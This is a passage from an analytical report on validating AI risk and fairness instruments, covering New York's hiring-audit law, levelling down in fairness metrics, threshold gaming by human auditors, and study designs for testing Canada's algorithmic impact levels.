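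The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". The review also found that 75% of test calls went to the wrong place. At the same 32 companies, the city found one potential violation and the Comptroller's staff found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Such a large difference suggests that even officials can't reliably tell which companies comply.

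The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more staff. That warning is about the department's work in general, so it is only weak evidence about hiring audits. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

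### Why published audits are a poor sample

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and an employer with a bad result has reasons to decide that it doesn't. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer that publishes nothing faces a fine only if the city finds out, and the fine is at most $1,500 a day.

Suppose 200 employers use hiring software, and half of the tools have at least one ratio below 0.8. If 20% of employers with good results publish them and only 5% of those with bad results do, the public will see 20 good audits and five bad ones. A reader would conclude that 80% of tools have no ratio below 0.8, when the true share is 50%.

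There is some evidence that employers hold back audits. Wright and colleagues report interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. But employers are far from withholding every unfavourable result, as the 53% figure shows. Nobody knows how many audits are missing, so the published ones can't show how biased hiring software in New York is, or whether the law has made it less biased.

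### How equal approval rates can harm borrowers

A fairness rule can meet its target and still harm the people it was supposed to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues modelled this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In the model, borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay a loan and fall if they default. In simulations based on US credit data, a repaid loan added 75 points and a default took away 150. If *p* is the chance that a borrower repays, the expected change in the borrower's score is

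*75p − 150(1 − p)*

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if *p*, the chance of repaying, is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, a profit-maximising bank will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so its loans will raise scores on average. A rule that requires equal approval rates can push the bank into lending to people with a much lower chance of repaying.

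In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Share of the group approved | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.3 |
| 60% | +6.8 |
| 90% | −4.5 |

If a rule requires a bank to approve both groups at the same rate, the bank chooses the rate that is most profitable overall. That rate may be far too high for the disadvantaged group if the other group is much larger and safer to lend to. A moderate increase in lending helps the disadvantaged group. At a 60% approval rate, the group still gains, but less than it would have without the rule. At 90%, it is worse off than if nobody had received a loan.

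The result depends on several assumptions. The model measures well-being by credit score, although a loan may be worth having even if it lowers the borrower's score. It covers only one round of lending, so it can't show whether the harm grows or fades. In its basic form, it also assumes that the bank knows each person's chance of repaying. If the bank underestimates that chance for the disadvantaged group, extra lending is more likely to help, and Liu and colleagues found that fairness rules did better under this kind of error.

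They also examined a rule that equalises approval rates among people who would repay, and found that it too could help or harm depending on the circumstances. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp cite the model when they argue for equal false positive rates, which is a different rule, so the model supports their argument only indirectly.

### Equality by making results worse

A developer can also close a gap between groups without helping anyone. Suppose software detects 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. The developer could make the rates equal by ignoring some of the software's warnings for the first group until its detection rate falls to 70%. The software would then have a perfect score on the fairness metric, but it would miss 20 more cancers for every 100 in the first group.

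A fairness method can close the gap between groups by making some or all of them worse off, which Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that this happens easily because many methods penalise only the gap and ignore who gains or loses. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues applied existing fairness methods to image classifiers in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022). Many of the methods reduced accuracy for every group, including the most disadvantaged, and closed the gap because the best-served groups lost most. These experiments covered only image recognition, so they don't show how often levelling down happens in hiring or lending.

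The impact ratio also allows levelling down. If a screening tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.70. If the employer tightens the standard for men until only 40% pass, the ratio rises to 0.875, but no more women pass. New York's audits must include selection rates, so a reader could notice this by comparing reports from consecutive years, but readers often can't get both reports. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address.

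Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum level of performance for every group. A hospital could require the software to detect at least 85% of cancers in each group, and the developer could meet that requirement only by improving detection in the second group.

### Incentives around a threshold

The clearest documented case of reporting just inside a limit comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced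 their pollution.

New York's employers and software vendors also choose and pay their auditors. The city's rule bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but an auditor may still want to be hired again next year. This makes similar behaviour plausible, but nobody has shown that New York's auditors falsify their results. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the pressure towards 0.8 comes from employers' fear of lawsuits under other laws.

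The evidence about AI scores is of uneven quality:

- One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, in order to comply with the law. This is a documented change of behaviour, and a legal one.
- Developers who rebuild hiring models until they pass a comparison of selection rates may be trying to avoid lawsuits, as Raghavan and Kim point out, though the developers describe it as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination.
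- A Canadian department could try different answers until its system reached a lower impact level, but no published evidence shows that any department has.
- A developer could stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations to stay outside California's law. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, but this alone says nothing about its motive, and the company has itself recommended a lower threshold.
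- A limit on perplexity would be easy to game, according to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, but no such limit exists yet.

Researchers could look for manipulation by counting the results just above and just below a threshold. If 40 published ratios fell between 0.80 and 0.82 and only eight between 0.78 and 0.80, chance probably wouldn't explain the difference. The pattern still wouldn't prove fraud, because employers might have withheld the lower results or improved their tools just enough to pass.

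### The benefits claimed for scoring

Supporters of Local Law 144 expected disclosure to help jobseekers avoid biased tools and to encourage employers to buy fairer ones. There is little sign that disclosure has helped jobseekers. The students who failed to find an audit had clicked through an average of 19 pages, and none of the reports that students did find explained the results well enough to guide an applicant's decision.

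Disclosure has been more useful to researchers. Before the law, outsiders had almost no figures on how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have published a dataset of all 116 audits, which anyone can use to look for disparities or check an auditor's arithmetic. The audits also report results for combinations of race and sex, which can reveal a disadvantage for, say, Asian women that separate figures for women and for Asian applicants would hide.

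Scoring may also lead people to consider harm earlier. An employer that must commission an audit before using a tool may ask the vendor questions it would otherwise ask only after a complaint. The classroom study of impact questionnaires offers some support, though its students noticed new concerns even when their form produced no score. To find out whether New York's audits have the same effect, researchers would have to compare what employers bought, and whom they hired, before and after the law.

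## How an instrument can be validated

A government can test its risk questionnaire with methods that psychologists and education researchers have used for decades. No single study can validate an instrument, and some studies cost far more than others, so an evaluator first has to decide which claims about the score most need evidence.

### Kane's validity argument

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) describes a way to judge whether a score is valid for a particular use. The evaluator states how people will use the score, lists every inference between the answers and the final decision, and looks for evidence against the weakest inference. If any inference fails, the decision is no longer justified, even if the others are well supported.

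Canada uses its impact levels to decide which safeguards a system needs. The claim that a Level III system needs stricter safeguards than a Level II system depends on four inferences:

| Inference | What has to be true | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from the facts to a score | Officials answer accurately, and the points reflect how much each answer matters | The point values have no published justification |
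| Generalisation: from one team's score to the score any competent team would give | Another team would arrive at the same level | Nobody has published a test of this |
| Extrapolation: from the level to potential harm | Without safeguards, Level III systems would do more harm than Level II systems | Complicated data can add more points than severe effects |
| Decision: from potential harm to safeguards | The extra safeguards prevent enough harm to justify their cost | The people who check decisions can miss errors |

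The extrapolation inference looks weakest because the score depends heavily on data. The decision inference is also doubtful. Level III requires a person to make the final decision, but in the ArriveCAN case the border officers never saw the error, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

Because the claim concerns two neighbouring levels, the evaluator needs many systems near the boundary between them. Suppose harm also had four grades, with equal numbers of systems in each, and the form always identified the lowest and highest grades correctly but assigned the middle two by coin toss. The levels would still have a correlation of 0.90 with harm, even though systems in Level II and Level III would be equally harmful on average.

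### An expert panel on coverage

The industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a simple way to summarise expert opinion in *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity* (1975). Each member of a panel marks every question as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The content validity ratio for a question is

*CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)*

where *N* is the size of the panel and *n* is the number of members who call the question essential. The ratio is 1 if everyone does, 0 if half do, and negative if fewer than half do. If 8 of 10 experts call a question essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.60, just under Lawshe's cut-off of 0.62 for ten experts. With nine votes it is 0.80, and the question passes.

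The cut-off guards against agreement by chance. If ten experts each decided by coin toss, eight or more would choose "essential" 5.5% of the time, and nine or more 1.1% of the time.

For Canada's form, the panel could include administrative lawyers, privacy specialists, engineers and frontline officials. It should also include people who have been through automated decisions, because they may notice problems that the others miss. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, gives the example of a team that wants to measure text that demeans social groups. Disabled people point out that the team has overlooked the common pattern of calling them "inspirational".

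The panel members should list the harms a government system could cause before they see the form, since Johnson and Heidari's students tended to think of whatever their form mentioned. The list is necessary because Lawshe's ratio covers only the questions on the form, so it can't show that one is missing. The panel also needs to be told what a question should be essential for. A question about links to other IT systems may be essential for planning a project but barely help to assess harm.

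The form would do badly if several panel members independently listed a harm it does not cover, such as a long wait for a decision, or if questions below the cut-off carried many points. For example, if those questions were worth 40 of the 169 points, almost a quarter of the maximum score would come from questions that the panel did not consider essential.

### Independent assessment of the same systems

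To test generalisation, two outside teams assess each system from the same documents, without knowing each other's answers or the level the department assigned. The evaluator then compares the three levels. Disagreement between the outside teams would suggest that the questions are unclear. If the outside teams agreed but the department's levels were usually lower, the likelier explanation would be that the department was lenient.

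Cohen's kappa suits two fixed raters, but a study like this would probably use different pairs of teams for different systems. For ordered categories and changing raters, Caban recommends Krippendorff's alpha:

*α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected by chance, with larger differences between levels weighted more heavily. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scores of safety or risk, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether an organisation can deploy a system or has complied with a rule. Canada's levels set legal duties, so the 0.80 minimum would apply to them.

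Tempest-Walters' minimum of 0.61 comes from a widely used scale that, as Caban points out, researchers developed for human raters in behavioural science. But Caban's own minimums for high-stakes scores are also proposals, and no experiment has shown that 0.80 is enough. A government could instead decide how many systems it is willing to put at the wrong level. Officials can weigh a disagreement rate more easily than an alpha. If two teams disagreed about 12 of 60 borderline systems, the rate would be 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%.

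Researchers often skip this step. Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, and 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrected for chance.

### Comparison with other measures

Two measures can agree because they reflect the same construct or because they share a method. For instance, an official who plays down every problem will give low answers on any form, so two forms filled in by that official will tend to agree. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed this problem by recommending that researchers measure at least two constructs, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

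The obvious second construct to measure for Canada's instrument is technical complexity, because the score may reflect complicated data more than harm. Officials would complete the usual form and a separate checklist on complexity. A panel would read the case files, interview the staff and rate potential harm and complexity without seeing the officials' answers. The correlations below are invented to show two possible results.

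| Comparison | Construct | Method | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official score and panel's rating of harm | Same | Different | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Complexity checklist and panel's rating of complexity | Same | Different | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Official score and complexity checklist | Different | Same | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Official score and panel's rating of complexity | Different | Different | 0.20 | 0.60 |

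In the last column, the official score follows the panel's view of complexity much more closely than its view of harm. That result would be strong evidence against interpreting the levels as measures of impact.

The panel would need the same written definition of harm as the form. Wallach and colleagues point out that when two instruments define a concept differently, nobody can tell whether a difference in their results comes from the definitions or from the measurement. Canada's form and the US form could therefore give different results for the same system without either being badly made.

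### Systems already known to differ in harm

An evaluator can also apply the form to old systems whose effects are on record. One group might include the income calculation in Britain's Universal Credit and the US software that used health costs as a measure of need. The comparison group would be systems that auditors examined just as closely without finding serious harm. Researchers would reconstruct what each developer knew before launch, remove names and outcomes, and give the files to assessors. They would also ask whether the assessors had recognised any of the cases.

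With ten harmful and ten harmless systems, there are 100 ways to pair one of each. If the scores were random, the harmful system would score higher in about 50 pairs, though chance could produce anything from about 24 to 76. A result of 85 would support the form, while 55 would be alarming because these are easy cases with large differences in harm.

For the same reason, success would prove little about Levels II and III. The reconstructed files may also contain hints that seem important only in hindsight.

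### Follow-up of outcomes

A follow-up study begins with scores that are locked at launch. Safeguards can hide a real difference in risk, so the evaluator can compare systems within the same level. For example, systems that score 30% and 48% are both at Level II and have the same legal duties. If the score reflects risk, systems near the top of the band should do more harm on average than those near the bottom. The evaluator would still have to record any safeguards that departments added voluntarily.

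Comparing systems just below and just above the boundary tests the decision inference. A system scoring 49% and one scoring 51% should be about equally risky, but only the second needs a human decision-maker. If the systems just above the boundary did no less harm than those just below it, the extra safeguards would appear to achieve little.

Such studies must be very large when harms are rare. Suppose that 2% of low-scoring systems and 6% of high-scoring ones cause serious harm in a year. An evaluator would need about 375 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Canada's whole register of government AI systems had 409 entries, fewer than the roughly 750 systems this study would need.

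Reviewers could get more information from each system by checking a random sample of its decisions and rating the severity of any errors. This would also avoid the uneven reporting that affects incident databases. A sample of a few hundred decisions would still miss a disaster that happens once in ten years.

### What researchers have tested for AI

Many organisations publish tools for responsible AI without testing them. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 such tools and found evidence of validation for 82, or 36.3%. The paper reports 151 tools without validation, but 226 minus 82 is 144.

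Kuehnert and colleagues defined validation loosely, counting a test of the code or a hypothetical case study as well as a pilot in a real organisation. A hypothetical case study can show how to use a tool, but not whether it prevents harm. Model cards, for example, were supported by two hypothetical case studies, and later research found that the cards' emphasis on accuracy led people to overlook other harms.

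The review relied only on each tool's own documentation, so some of the 144 tools may have had independent tests later. It also excluded tools written for governments or policymakers. The percentage is therefore a sign that developers in this field rarely test their tools, but it is not an estimate for official instruments.

*Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) describes a rare example of repeated testing. In its 54-question instrument, one language model rates other models' answers on nine qualities, with six questions for each. At first, ratings on the six questions about handling complexity were almost unrelated. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely ratings on a set of questions are related, was 0.008. After several revisions, alpha was at least 0.77 for all nine sets in a sample of 1,774 answers.

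The early questions about tool use were consistent with each other, with a respectable alpha of 0.758, but they measured the wrong thing because they penalised models for not using tools when the experiment had given them none. The study is good evidence that developers can find and repair faulty questions, but it mainly examines consistency within the instrument. Such evidence would help little in validating Canada's additive score, whose questions don't need to correlate.

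Other work proposes methods without testing them. Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to define a concept explicitly in writing before they build anything to measure it. They criticise two stereotyping benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for lacking such a definition. Without one, crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a factually true generalisation about a group was a stereotype. The advice is sensible, but Wallach and colleagues did not test whether teams that follow it produce better instruments.

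*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Its example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. A high score is reasonable evidence that a model can answer similar questions, but much weaker evidence of general reasoning. The paper's ratings of how well the test supports each claim are subjective, and it reports no new data. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) turns the framework into questions for policymakers to ask about what a developer claims, what it tested and whether the two match.

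The same approach helps with Canada's levels. Almost by definition, a Level III system usually has more of the risk factors on the government's list than a lower-level one. The claim that it could also do more harm needs the studies described above. If they did not support this second claim, the government could still use the form as a checklist, but it would have to stop describing the result as a level of impact.

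### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has gone further and collected data in a pilot with seven AI applications from five organisations, reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). The applications had to discuss television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. NIST tested them using fixed prompts, testers who tried to break the rules, and people who used the applications normally. Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations.

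NIST combined the results into an index from 0 to 10, on which higher scores mean more risk. NIST (2025) published three examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Attempts to break the rules | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

In each example, the overall score equals the highest of the three results. Averaging the results would lower the meal planner's score from 6.30 to 4.16. Taking the highest result prevents a good result from hiding a bad one, but it also means a single weak test can determine the score. The fixed-prompt test for meal planning had only eight prompts, and one was a request for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

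The three methods also gave the meal planner very different scores. They may have detected different problems, or some may not have measured the intended construct well. Three examples are too few to tell which, and NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task.

In NIST's ARIA pilot, "validity" meant how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use. NIST therefore measured the quality of the applications and did not establish whether the index itself is a valid measure of risk. It left weighting and measurement uncertainty for future work.

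Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) explain the mathematics behind the index in *Branching Out* and say its constructs should be validated. They consider the method better for describing AI models than for comparing them until it can express uncertainty. According to an interview with the programme's lead published by AFCEA, a professional association, ARIA is a research programme that NIST did not design for oversight or certification. The pilot showed that evaluators can combine several kinds of test in a way that outsiders can inspect. A regulator would need much more evidence before basing legal duties on the result.

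### Whether contested concepts can be validated

Critics of measurement argue that nobody can validate a score for fairness, because no experiment can show which definition of fairness is right.

Jacobs and Wallach agree that choosing a definition is a question of values, but people who share a definition can still use evidence to check whether a metric captures it. Wallach and colleagues add that social scientists have studied contested concepts such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years. They also argue that people without technical training can object to a written definition much more easily than to one that exists only in software.

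This reply is convincing for a narrow claim, such as equal error rates. It is less convincing for a single official level, because the government has to combine effects on privacy, income and health, and people will weigh these differently.

An evaluator can at least find out how much the disagreement over weights matters by asking privacy advocates, benefit claimants and officials each to choose their own weights for the 65 risk questions. If a system is rated Level III under all three sets of weights, the government could assign that level without settling the dispute. If it is rated Level II under one set and Level IV under another, the published result should include both ratings, and someone accountable to the public should choose between them.

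### Acting before the studies are finished

Regulators often can't wait years for a follow-up study. A department without a score will still decide which systems to review, probably from officials' impressions, which nobody has validated either. Validation also takes money and staff from other work, and Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge that too much emphasis on it could stifle innovation.

Good reasons to start using an instrument early don't justify leaving it untested. A panel can review the questions within weeks, and teams can repeat assessments within months. Preparing for follow-up takes little work if the agency saves the original scores and starts checking decisions at launch. If it waits until someone asks for evidence, the records may no longer exist.

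Until better evidence is available, an agency can allow for error when it assigns safeguards. Suppose that wrongly giving a system the lighter Level II safeguards does five times as much damage as wrongly giving it the stricter Level III ones. The agency should then apply Level III whenever the chance that the system belongs there is above one in six. For borderline systems, this would often mean choosing the higher level.

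The argument from urgency also weakens with time. It is a fair defence of a new instrument, but Canada's directive had reached its fourth review by 2024. Frontier developers have a better excuse, because they may replace a model before a trial of it ends. They could still validate the test itself, for example by checking, across several generations of models, whether those that score higher on a written biology test also give people more help in the laboratory.

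### The size of a minimum study

A basic study of Canada's form could cover 60 systems, at least half of them near the boundary between Levels II and III, plus 20 older systems with known effects. Kaye counted only 22 published assessments in 2024, so the evaluator would have to include systems from the register that have never had one. The figures below are rough estimates.

| Part of the study | Assumptions | Working days |
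|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on coverage | 20 people for 2 days | 40 |
| Documents for the 60 systems | 3 days per system | 180 |
| Independent assessments | 2 teams of 3 people, 2 days per system | 720 |
| Panel ratings of harm and complexity | 5 experts, 2 hours per system | 80 |
| Older systems with known effects | 5 days of research and one team of 3 for 2 days per system | 220 |
| Analysis and management | One person for about nine months | 160 |
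| Total | | 1,400 |

At 220 working days a year, this is a little over six years of work for one person, or about a year for a larger group. At C$1,000 a day, it would cost C$1.4 million. Most of the cost comes from the independent assessments, so if a team needed one day per system instead of two, the total would fall to about 980 days.

Sixty systems would be enough to find serious faults but not small ones. If the official scores correlated at 0.60 with the panel's ratings of harm, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.74. The government could then rule out a very weak relationship, but it couldn't tell a fairly good form from a very good one.

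Checking outcomes would add about 400 working days of work each year if reviewers examined 200 decisions from each of the 60 systems and spent 15 minutes on each decision. To study rare and serious harms, Canada would have to combine its records with those of other governments. The governments would first have to agree on what counts as harm and assess their systems with the same questions.
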